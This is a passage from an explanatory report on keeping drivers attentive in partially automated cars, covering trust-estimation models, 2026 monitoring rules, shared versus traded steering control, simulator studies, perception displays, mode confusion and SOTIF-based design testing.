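x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + C + w(k)

x(k) is the driver's state at second k, and u(k) records whether the road is demanding, here meaning whether the car is in a construction zone. A, B and C are values the researchers fit to each driver, and w(k) covers everything the model leaves out. The model sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Most earlier methods assume a probability distribution for w(k), which takes a lot of data to estimate. Jeevanandam and Jain assume only that w(k) stays within certain bounds. Their method therefore produces a range of possible states, which it narrows whenever the driver switches the automation on or off or gives a rating.

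In a driving simulator test with 20 people, the estimates were better than two other methods at predicting whether a driver would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later, especially at the longer intervals. A car might use such an estimate to give an overtrusting driver more notice before a takeover.

That method is far from ready for use in a car on sale. The participants were 19 to 33 years old, and the simulated automation never failed, so the experiment could not show whether the estimates would identify a driver about to miss a failure. Participants rated their trust when the car stopped at an intersection, which is impractical on a motorway. Jeevanandam and Jain cite a 2024 study that estimated workload on real roads partly from steering and braking, but a driver who has handed both to the car produces neither signal.

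Halin and colleagues would combine signs of drowsiness, distraction, workload, emotion and intoxication, perhaps as a weighted average, into a "driver involvement deficit" from 0 to 1. A similar number describes how much of the driving the car cannot do. They add the two and subtract 1:

cumulative deficit = vehicle deficit + driver deficit − 1

If the result is positive, the driver and car together cannot do the whole task. A driver at 0.6 and a car at 0.5 give a result of 0.1, so the car should act, for example by stopping safely. This method is much like van Nes and colleagues' fitness plane, but it uses numbers instead of zones.

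Adding the two deficits can conceal a dangerous gap. A driver at 0.3 and a car at 0.4 give −0.3, which is a comfortable margin only if each covers what the other lacks. If the car's software can't recognise a stopped trailer and the driver is waiting for the car to brake, they will hit it despite the margin. Halin and colleagues assume perfect cooperation for this calculation, and they present the framework as a starting point for research.

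### What rules and ratings require in late 2026

European drivers now get much more monitoring than American ones, though the rules vary a good deal in strength.

| Rule or rating | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 cars | In force since September 2024; further amendments passed in June 2026 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | In force, with amendments under way or complete |
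| EU distraction warning | All new cars, including in manual driving | Compulsory since 7 July 2026 |
| UN Regulation 183 | The same kind of warning, for countries that adopt it | Passed in March 2026 |
| Euro NCAP protocol | Cars that Euro NCAP rates | Scheduled to apply from January 2026 |
| IIHS safeguard ratings | Level 2 systems | Voluntary; nearly all rated poor in 2024 |
| US federal rules | Level 2 cars | No equivalent standard |

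*Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports the June vote on amendments to Regulation 171. The amendments strengthen driver monitoring, but they also cover periods when the car does not ask for hands on the wheel, and manoeuvres that the car starts itself away from highways. During hands-off periods, checking the driver depends mostly on the camera. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would make these systems too much like automated driving.

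At the same meeting in January, China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The committee's chair said that safety data would be welcome. This is a weak answer, because each version of the regulation lets cars do more. A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow cars to travel at up to 130 km/h on roads that resemble highways without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

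A Level 3 car needs to detect whether the driver could take over. UN Regulation 157 governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the rules that UN bodies have been amending to accommodate newer automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a separate UN regulation on automated driving passed in June, and that an official told AFP he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

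Every new car in the EU must now have a distraction warning, Centrum.cz's *Nová auta v EU dostala dalšího hlídače* reports, but the requirement is limited. The European Commission requires a warning only when the driver looks into an area that starts 30 degrees below eye level and excludes the windows and their surroundings. Mütze calls systems that meet only this minimum "virtually useless", because drivers often hold phones higher than that or mount them on the dashboard. At 20 to 50 km/h, the system can wait six seconds before warning the driver, longer than at higher speeds, although pedestrians and cyclists are more common on such roads. Drivers can also switch the warning off until they next start the car. UN Regulation 183 follows the EU rule and passed by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

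Euro NCAP's standards are higher but optional, so a carmaker can still sell a car that scores nothing. Its draft protocol gives up to 30 points for driver engagement, including 15 for detecting long looks away from the road, repeated short looks and phone use. Another 10 are for impairment, sleep and unresponsive drivers, but only 2 of those are for detecting drink or drugs.

The UN rules for Level 2 do not apply in the United States, where carmakers decide how long a driver may look away. Federal officials can investigate a system after crashes, as they have with BlueCruise, but that is a slow way to find out that a system lets drivers look away for too long. To help make up for this, IIHS rates each system's safeguards. Motor1 reports that nearly all of the 14 carmakers it covered got poor ratings for driver monitoring.

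### False alarms, privacy and a better use for the camera

About half of the Tesla warnings in the IIHS study came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. These drivers may not have been attentive, but they were warned despite following the car's instructions. Casner and Hutchins observed that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings.

Even a much better monitor would raise many false alarms, because most drivers are attentive most of the time. For example, a monitor might correctly flag 95 percent of inattentive moments and wrongly flag 5 percent of attentive ones. If a driver is inattentive in 50 out of 1,000 moments, the monitor would flag about 48 of those and about 48 of the 950 attentive moments, so half of its warnings would be false.

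Manufacturers can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before they warn, but this also lets real distraction continue for longer. The EU tells them to keep false alarms to a minimum but sets no numerical limit. Euro NCAP assesses whether drivers find a system acceptable in everyday use, and gives no points to systems that can be turned off with a single push of a button. This is a sensible compromise, since a warning can't protect drivers who have switched it off in irritation, but it may also tempt manufacturers to warn too little.

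Many people will dislike having a camera pointed at their face. The EU's distraction rule forbids the system from identifying the driver and lets it continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function. This protects privacy but makes persistent misuse harder to deal with. A car that isn't allowed to recognise George McGee's face can't easily lock him out for a week or compare him with his sober driving. It could link the record to a key or user profile instead, but people share cars, so it might lock out the wrong person.

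The objection closest to Bainbridge's argument is that monitoring doesn't make supervision easier. A driver who struggles to watch an uneventful road for an hour still has to watch it, and an alarm goes off when they fail. The alarm may shorten each lapse, but it doesn't give the driver anything to do between alarms.

However, a monitor can be useful without requiring the driver to do anything. For many kinds of distraction, Euro NCAP gives about half of its points to cars that adjust their own safety systems when the driver looks away. Collision warnings or emergency braking must act at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one.

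At 130 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres in 200 milliseconds. If the emergency brakes slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, starting 7 metres sooner would turn a collision at 50 km/h into one at about 32 km/h. The driver doesn't have to notice anything, and a false alarm does little harm if the driver never hears it. This is close to Stanton's idea of automation that stays in the background. Earlier braking still depends on the car detecting the obstacle, so it would not have helped in the Jiangxi crash.

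## How controls and displays can allow for the limits of attention

A camera can prompt a driver to look at the road, but the prompt doesn't make watching a car that almost never fails any less dull. Designers can also change the job itself, through what the driver feels at the wheel and what the car displays. Psychologists know a good deal about how people will behave, and each fact in this table suggests a design, though every design has a drawback.

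| What people do | What a designer can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rare events | Display what the car has detected, so that a gap stands out | The driver may watch the display instead of the road |
| Forget which mode is on | Give each mode its own colour, or have fewer modes | Similar modes may end up looking the same |
| Need time to take over | Announce the change early and in stages | It works only for changes the car can foresee |
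| Lose alertness when they have little to do | Let the driver steer with the car's help | The driver gets less rest, and the wheel sometimes pulls the wrong way |
| Form habits around what the car allows | Leave the help on when the driver steers | Owners may expect other cars to do the same |

### Sharing the steering and trading it

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) takes its distinction between sharing control (acting at the same time) and trading it (taking turns) from a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank. A car that steers while its driver only watches is an example of traded control, although people often call it shared.

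Control counts as shared only if either partner could do the task alone. A lane-departure warning doesn't qualify, because the driver still does all the steering. A driver can also share one task and hand over another, for example by sharing the steering but leaving the speed to adaptive cruise control.

Haptic shared control works through the sense of touch. The steering wheel stays connected to the road wheels, and a motor adds its own torque, or turning force, to the driver's. A simple version of the rule for the motor is:

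automation torque = K × (desired angle − actual angle)

The angles are those of the steering wheel, and K sets how hard the motor pulls for each degree of difference between them. The driver steers alone if K is zero, while a very large K effectively leaves the steering to the automation, because hardly anyone could hold the wheel away from the automation's target angle.

Suppose a designer is choosing between a K of 0.1 and a K of 1 newton metre (Nm) per degree. If we ignore friction and the wheel's tendency to centre itself, the wheel settles where the driver's torque and the software's torque cancel out. In one situation, the software has failed to detect a broken-down trailer and is steering straight ahead, so the driver has to hold the wheel 20 degrees to the left. In the other, the software is steering correctly, but the driver accidentally pulls on the wheel with 1 Nm while reaching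 for a drink.

| | K = 0.1 Nm per degree | K = 1 Nm per degree |
|---|---|---|
| Torque the driver needs to steer around the trailer | 2 Nm | 20 Nm |
| How far the accidental pull turns the wheel | 10 degrees | 1 degree |

On a steering wheel with a 20 cm radius, a torque of 2 Nm takes a pull of 10 newtons at the rim, about the weight of a litre of water. Steering against the stiffer motor takes ten times as much force. Most people could manage that, but probably not quickly and precisely in an emergency. The weaker motor makes it easy for the driver to correct the car, but also to steer it out of its lane by mistake.

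Ideally K would be low when the software is wrong and high when the driver is wrong. The car can't set K this way in a silent failure, because the software doesn't detect its own error.

In effect, traded control keeps K high until the driver intervenes, then drops it to zero. The driver doesn't have to fight the automation for control of the wheel. But the wheel suddenly goes from heavy to light, and if the driver lets go again, neither the driver nor the automation is steering.

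### The case for each

For about ten years, de Winter and Abbink have argued over these arrangements in front of their students, with Petermeijer as referee. They agree on six pitfalls of automation: people lose track of the situation or the automation's mode, lose their skills, have too little to do and then too much, take more risks, rely too much on the automation, or get annoyed and switch it off.

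Abbink blames these problems on trading control between driver and automation. Drivers who share the steering feel how the car is about to steer, so they should notice an impending error sooner. He cites a 2008 simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve without alerting the driver. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while those who had left the steering to the automation all ran off the road.

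In another simulator study he cites, drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane better than either drivers alone or the automation alone. (The automation was a weak opponent, since it was the same gentle guidance with nobody holding the wheel.)

He thinks traded control is best once a manufacturer is willing to take responsibility for what the automation does. His argument for shared control is therefore about cars whose drivers must be able to intervene at any moment, which includes every Level 2 car.

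De Winter replies that sharing control has very little benefit and still lets the driver make mistakes. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 cm with haptic guidance. They also drove faster with the guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The 1.3 cm improvement hardly justifies the extra 7 km/h, though the researchers found that they could prevent the speeding by weakening the guidance above a set speed.

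De Winter's strongest evidence comes from an experiment on emergency steering to avoid a pedestrian. He uses its results to estimate how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the software steered correctly in 99 percent of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 percent. The automation alone would have 10 collisions, strong haptic guidance 55 and weak guidance 228. Weak guidance does worst because the driver still has to steer correctly, and many drivers in an emergency don't.

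This calculation assumes that the software always responds. When the researchers tested automation that didn't respond at all, traded control led to more collisions than shared control. That case is the most like the Jiangxi crash, in which the car never detected the trailer. De Winter's figures are a good argument for letting a car steer itself when it has recognised an emergency, but they don't show who should be steering when it hasn't.

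Abbink wants to leave emergency functions out of the debate, because no driver keeps a foot on the accelerator and trusts the emergency brakes to stop the car. De Winter says this dodges a counterexample. Abbink seems right, since supervision is dangerous when drivers come to rely on the automation for ordinary driving. Stanton's distinction between foreground and background automation depends on the same point.

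Abbink and de Winter also disagree about whether drivers who keep steering stay in practice, and there is very little evidence to settle it. Abbink expects that they will, while de Winter points to research in which physical guidance did not help people learn a movement and sometimes hindered them. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who had not practised a tracking task for one or two years did worse when they returned to it but recovered within about 15 minutes. This quick recovery is reassuring for a driver who goes back to manual driving on a quiet road, but less so for one who has to swerve at once.

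The most practical objection to shared control is that the driver and the software can steer against each other, as when the driver starts to change lanes and the software steers to keep the car in its lane. Software that predicts the driver's intentions will sometimes be wrong. Drivers in a 2017 study trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the lane-keeping was uncomfortable, and a driver who switches the assistance off gets no benefit from it.

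Petermeijer thinks both men have picked the evidence that suits them. He and others compared traded and shared control on a test track, using the same software, which guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over, while with shared control the wheel pulled against them as they corrected the car. Both arrangements are annoying, but drivers preferred shared control.

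He would choose according to how complex the surroundings are. Traded control suits simple conditions in which the car can give plenty of notice and reach safety by itself. Shared control suits busier ones in which nobody can say in advance how much time the driver will have. In the most difficult traffic, the driver should steer alone. Petermeijer's chart of this is hypothetical, and he admits there is little evidence that sharing keeps the driver's mind on the road as well as their hands on the wheel. (Having to hold the wheel didn't help drivers on Volvo's test track, but they weren't sharing the steering.)

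Petermeijer gives the motorway, which looks simple, as an example of where traded control works. But by his own conditions, traded control there needs a car that reliably warns the driver in time. A Level 2 car can fail on a motorway without warning, so a car that meets his conditions would be much closer to Level 3.

### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcycle

De Winter and colleagues complained that few experiments compare the two arrangements directly. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares them in a driving simulator, using silent failures.

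The 24 drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community in Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, repeatedly pulling out to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. The software steered along a recorded route. On every automated run, that route led into the side of a motorcycle, as if the software had failed to detect it, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

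Each driver did four runs with shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, the automation disengaged when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque, and gradually returned once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied overall.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded | p-value |
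|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | 1.33 shorter | < 0.001 |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 longer | 0.03 |
| Greatest torque from the driver | 0.57 lower | < 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 higher | < 0.001 |

The researchers found no significant difference in how smoothly the car moved, how often drivers reversed their steering, how far they strayed from the recorded route, or how strongly driver and automation pulled against each other.

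The difference in reaction time is large, but George and colleagues measured it differently in the two arrangements. They counted a driver as having reacted when the two torques began to conflict under shared control, and when the automation gave way under traded control. Someone holding a wheel resists slightly as it turns, perhaps before deciding anything, so some of the difference may come from the measurement. Abbink would count that resistance as an advantage, because he wants the car to use the driver's reflexes.

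Time to collision is a fairer comparison. It also favours shared control, though by much less. Crashes were not among the measures.

Drivers rated shared control higher than the other arrangement for control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust, although George and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. Drivers felt about equally responsible in both arrangements. The more the torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them, even though the software never adapted to any of them.

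Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. A late reaction needs a bigger movement, which the driver may notice more. Whatever the reason, a manufacturer that tunes its steering until owners feel in control could end up with drivers who react later.

The researchers had warned the drivers that the system might fail, and it then failed eight times in about 14 minutes. The study is therefore some evidence that shared control helps people correct a failure they expect. It can't show whether someone who has shared the steering for six months would still pay attention.

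### Help that stays on while the driver steers

Some carmakers already sell cooperative steering, a form of shared control in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. When Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation for *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while Tesla's and General Motors' were not.

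Most owners in all four groups thought their system was cooperative. They were right about the Ford and Nissan systems. But if a Tesla owner moves over to give a lorry more room, then relaxes and expects the car to carry on steering, there may be nobody steering.

Owners were also confused about whether they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Many whose systems required it thought they could drive hands-free for long periods, and some owners of hands-free systems thought they couldn't.

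Mueller and colleagues then showed the owners videos of driving situations, some more hazardous than others. In every situation, owners of cooperative systems were more likely to want to steer towards one side of the lane. When a large vehicle was in the next lane, they were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel.

This fits the idea that drivers' habits depend on what the car allows. If steering switches the assistance off, a driver has a reason not to steer, but if the assistance stays on, the driver can make small corrections without losing it. However, the survey recorded what people said they would do, and people who already like to steer may be more likely to buy a Ford or a Nissan.

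Many drivers already believe that these systems are cooperative, and it's easier to build them that way than to teach millions of owners otherwise. Cooperative steering also removes a change of mode, so drivers have one fewer thing to notice. De Winter fairly objects that the motor's torque may be too faint to feel when the driver and car steer the same way. The driver then can't tell by touch whether the help is on, so the car still needs a clear display.

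### Displays of what the car perceives and plans

Norman wanted automation to give feedback like a first officer who mentions that he is having to correct more and more. In a silent failure, the car can't warn the driver because it hasn't detected a fault, but it can still display what it has detected around it. A driver who sees a pedestrian on the road but not on the display has a clue that the car won't brake.

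Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. A head-up display added images to the driver's view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing where the car planned to go over the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

Each driver faced six silent failures, in which no alarm was given. In half of them, the hazard was hidden at first, as when a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board. When the car failed, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both.

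The boxes helped drivers understand the situation. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of it 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a questionnaire where the average was 5.2. They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the line, so the extra information may have hindered drivers.

The green line mainly raised trust. Drivers who saw it rated their trust 16 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both displays rated it 21 points higher. The average rating was 46. This increase is worrying because the car kept failing to respond to hazards, and high trust was associated with crashing on Volvo's test track.

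Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by making drivers more aware, since more aware drivers were more likely to succeed. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had turned out.

Adding the direct and indirect estimates gives a rough total effect for each display. On the scale of the researchers' model, it is 0.44 for the boxes, 0.19 for the boxes and line together, and −0.02 for the line alone. The direct estimates are too uncertain for these totals to prove much, but the totals suggest that showing the car's plans can make people trust it more without making them better at catching its mistakes. The question is still open, because an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found that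 a projected path improved responses to silent failures.

Darkness and hidden hazards affected takeovers much more clearly than any display did. Drivers took over with about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night, and about 1.1 seconds less when hazards were hidden.

A missing box is also another rare event that the driver has to notice. Someone who has seen the car mark thousands of pedestrians correctly may start to look for boxes instead of pedestrians. The drivers in this study met six failures in one trip and had practised with another, so they had little chance to form that habit.

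### Keeping track of the mode

*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO, 2025) traces mode confusion to three kinds of mistake. A driver may misread what the car is doing and think, for example, that cruise control has slowed the car for traffic when a hill has slowed it. A driver may not know what a system can do, and expect emergency braking to respond to animals when it detects only vehicles. Or a driver may not realise what a limitation means for safety, and look away from the road while using a system that can't handle merging traffic.

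A light that shows the current mode helps a driver who has forgotten which one is on, but does little for a driver who doesn't know what that mode requires, so the two mistakes need different remedies.

Sometimes the remedy is as simple as moving a lever, which costs little and requires drivers to learn nothing new. Endsley, a researcher who recorded her experiences with a Tesla Model S over six months, found that mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever, so several times she meant to change lanes and the car sped up instead.

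Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a 2020 road study in which drivers of the same model believed the car was steering when it was controlling only its speed, or nothing at all. They often discovered their mistake from the researcher in the car or from how the car moved, rather than from the display. One man noticed that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing only after he realised he was having to steer.

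If a car shows a symbol while the steering help is on but gives no signal when it goes off, the driver has to notice that the symbol has disappeared. People are bad at noticing that something is missing, so the car should give a signal as well. The signal has to be hard to miss without being so irritating that owners disable it.

In *Guidelines safe HMI design* (2023), van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues tried to make the mode visible throughout the car. Their guidelines come from MEDIATOR, the project that developed van Nes and colleagues' ideas. Its interface lit the cabin bright amber for assisted driving and a dimmer purple for piloted driving, in which the driver doesn't have to supervise. The displays and lights in the steering wheel used the same colours. A driver might notice amber light without looking down at an icon.

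The interface's weakness is that it uses one colour for modes that differ in important ways. "Assisted" covers both Level 1, where the car may control only its speed, and Level 2, where it also steers. If the colours follow that definition, the cabin stays amber when lane centring drops out and cruise control continues, which is one of the errors the 2020 study recorded. "Piloted" covers Levels 3 and 4, so a driver couldn't know from the colour alone whether it was safe to sleep. More colours would fix this, but drivers would have to remember them all.

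### Takeovers in stages

The MEDIATOR guidelines began from five principles:

- Treat the whole cabin as one interface, including the entertainment and the climate control.
- Use the same sequence of signals for every change of control.
- Build on what drivers already know from other cars and devices.
- Make the system something drivers want to use, by giving them trust, comfort and some freedom to choose.
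- Leave carmakers room to express their brand.

The fixed sequence, which the guidelines call a ritual, is the most useful of these for takeovers. It consists of three signals with an interval between each, then the change of control. The order never changes, but the length of the intervals and the strength and type of the signals depend on how urgent the change is. After a dozen unhurried takeovers, a driver knows what comes next when a hurried one begins.

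Van Grondelle and colleagues also advise that the car should give the reason for the handover and, after the first "wake-up call", keep the driver attentive until the takeover. An urgent request should be intrusive and engage several senses at once. Drivers in MEDIATOR's tests liked lights in the steering wheel that counted down to the takeover. The guidelines also recommend letting drivers adjust the timing of warnings, which could make the warnings less irritating but lets an overconfident driver choose too little time.

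Handing over to the driver in stages takes time. *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf that the University of York publishes for the car industry, cites research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a driver to take over comfortably. A car can easily give that much notice before a motorway exit, but not when it suddenly stops detecting the lane markings. MEDIATOR's road tests encountered the same limit.

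MEDIATOR used the same ritual for demands and for suggestions, such as offering to drive when the driver received a text message. If most of the rituals a driver sees are offers that can be ignored, the driver may be slower to respond to a demand. Offering to drive when a text arrives also makes sense only if the car can drive unsupervised. In a Level 2 car, drivers would learn from the offer to switch on the automation in order to read messages.

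The project also tried an interface that could invite bored drivers to play a trivia quiz. That may suit a driver waiting to take over in a Level 3 car, but not one who has to watch the road.

The principles also conflict. Drivers can build on what they know only if cars are alike, but carmakers want their cars to be different. Bloomfield and colleagues describe someone who is used to one highly automated car and then rents a different one. Even after learning what the rental car can do, the driver may fall back into old habits and leave it a task it doesn't perform. For steering and modes, the safety benefit of making cars alike seems to outweigh the branding benefit of making them different.

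### Checking the driver a design assumes

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that manufacturers write down what a design needs the driver to do, then find out whether an average driver can do it. They say recent accidents blamed on human error may have come from wrong assumptions in the design.

Engineers already have a method that could include this check. Most safety work on a car's electronics deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. A separate standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. Engineers look for an insufficiency in the design and a triggering condition that makes it hazardous. For example, a camera may not detect low-contrast objects, which becomes dangerous in fog.

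SOTIF also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver looking away when the system needs supervision. It doesn't cover abuse, which van der Ploeg and colleagues define as use by a driver who is incapable of driving when needed. SOTIF therefore seems to exclude drunk drivers, and perhaps exhausted ones.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues applied this thinking to interfaces for the Dutch authorities, who are considering whether to assess human factors before approving a car for sale. In one of their examples, a driver on a motorway tries to switch on a hands-free system but presses the button next to it. The display doesn't show which mode is on, so the driver lets go of the wheel, and the car drifts into another vehicle. No part of the car has broken, but pressing the wrong button is the triggering condition and the missing feedback is the insufficiency.

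Their analysis stops once the driver is confused, because what follows depends on the traffic. They designed the method to start from the finished interface and documents such as the owner's manual, so that an approval authority could use it without having taken part in the design.

The same reasoning can turn an assumption into a test. An imaginary car might show that lane centring is off only by turning a small green icon grey. The assumption to test is that the driver notices when lane centring has switched off.

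| Step | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The driver notices and steers before the car leaves its lane |
| Hazard | Nobody is steering, and the car drifts into the next lane |
| Insufficiency | A small icon changes colour, with no sound or vibration |
| Triggering condition | The driver brushes a control, or the lane markings fade |
| Foreseeable misuse | The driver is looking at a phone, with both hands off the wheel |
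| Test criterion | Drivers who are looking away and don't expect a switch-off still steer before a tyre touches the line |

The triggering condition is realistic, since drivers in the Gothenburg study switched Level 2 off by accident.

The next step is to work out how long the driver has before the car leaves its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the road curves with radius R and the car goes straight on, it drifts sideways by about d² / 2R after travelling a distance d. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, it reaches the edge of the lane after 40 metres, or 1.1 seconds at 130 km/h. On a gentler curve of 4,000 metres, it takes 80 metres, or 2.2 seconds.

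A driver who is looking at a phone has almost no chance of noticing a grey icon and steering within 1.1 seconds, so no test is needed to show that the design fails. The manufacturer could have the car sound a tone, vibrate the wheel and keep steering for another four seconds. The car could keep steering after an accidental touch, but if it had lost the lane markings, it would need another way to follow the road, such as a map.

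The manufacturer can then test the improved design with, say, 60 drivers. If all of them steer in time, it can be 95 percent confident that drivers miss fewer than about 5 percent of switch-offs. But if lane centring switches off unexpectedly once every 1,000 km, a 5 percent miss rate would mean one unsteered drift every 20,000 km, a distance many people drive in a year or two. The manufacturer would have to test far more drivers, make accidental switch-offs much rarer, or add a function that steers the car back into its lane whether or not lane centring is on, so that safety depends much less on whether the driver notices.

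Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a car's model of driver behaviour can go out of date as people get used to the automation, so the manufacturer should repeat the test with people who have owned the car for months. They also point out that engineers correct the dangerous mistakes that test drivers report, so the remaining ones tend to be the hardest to notice. A customer's chance of missing a failure could therefore rise as the software improves, even if the customer is as attentive as before.
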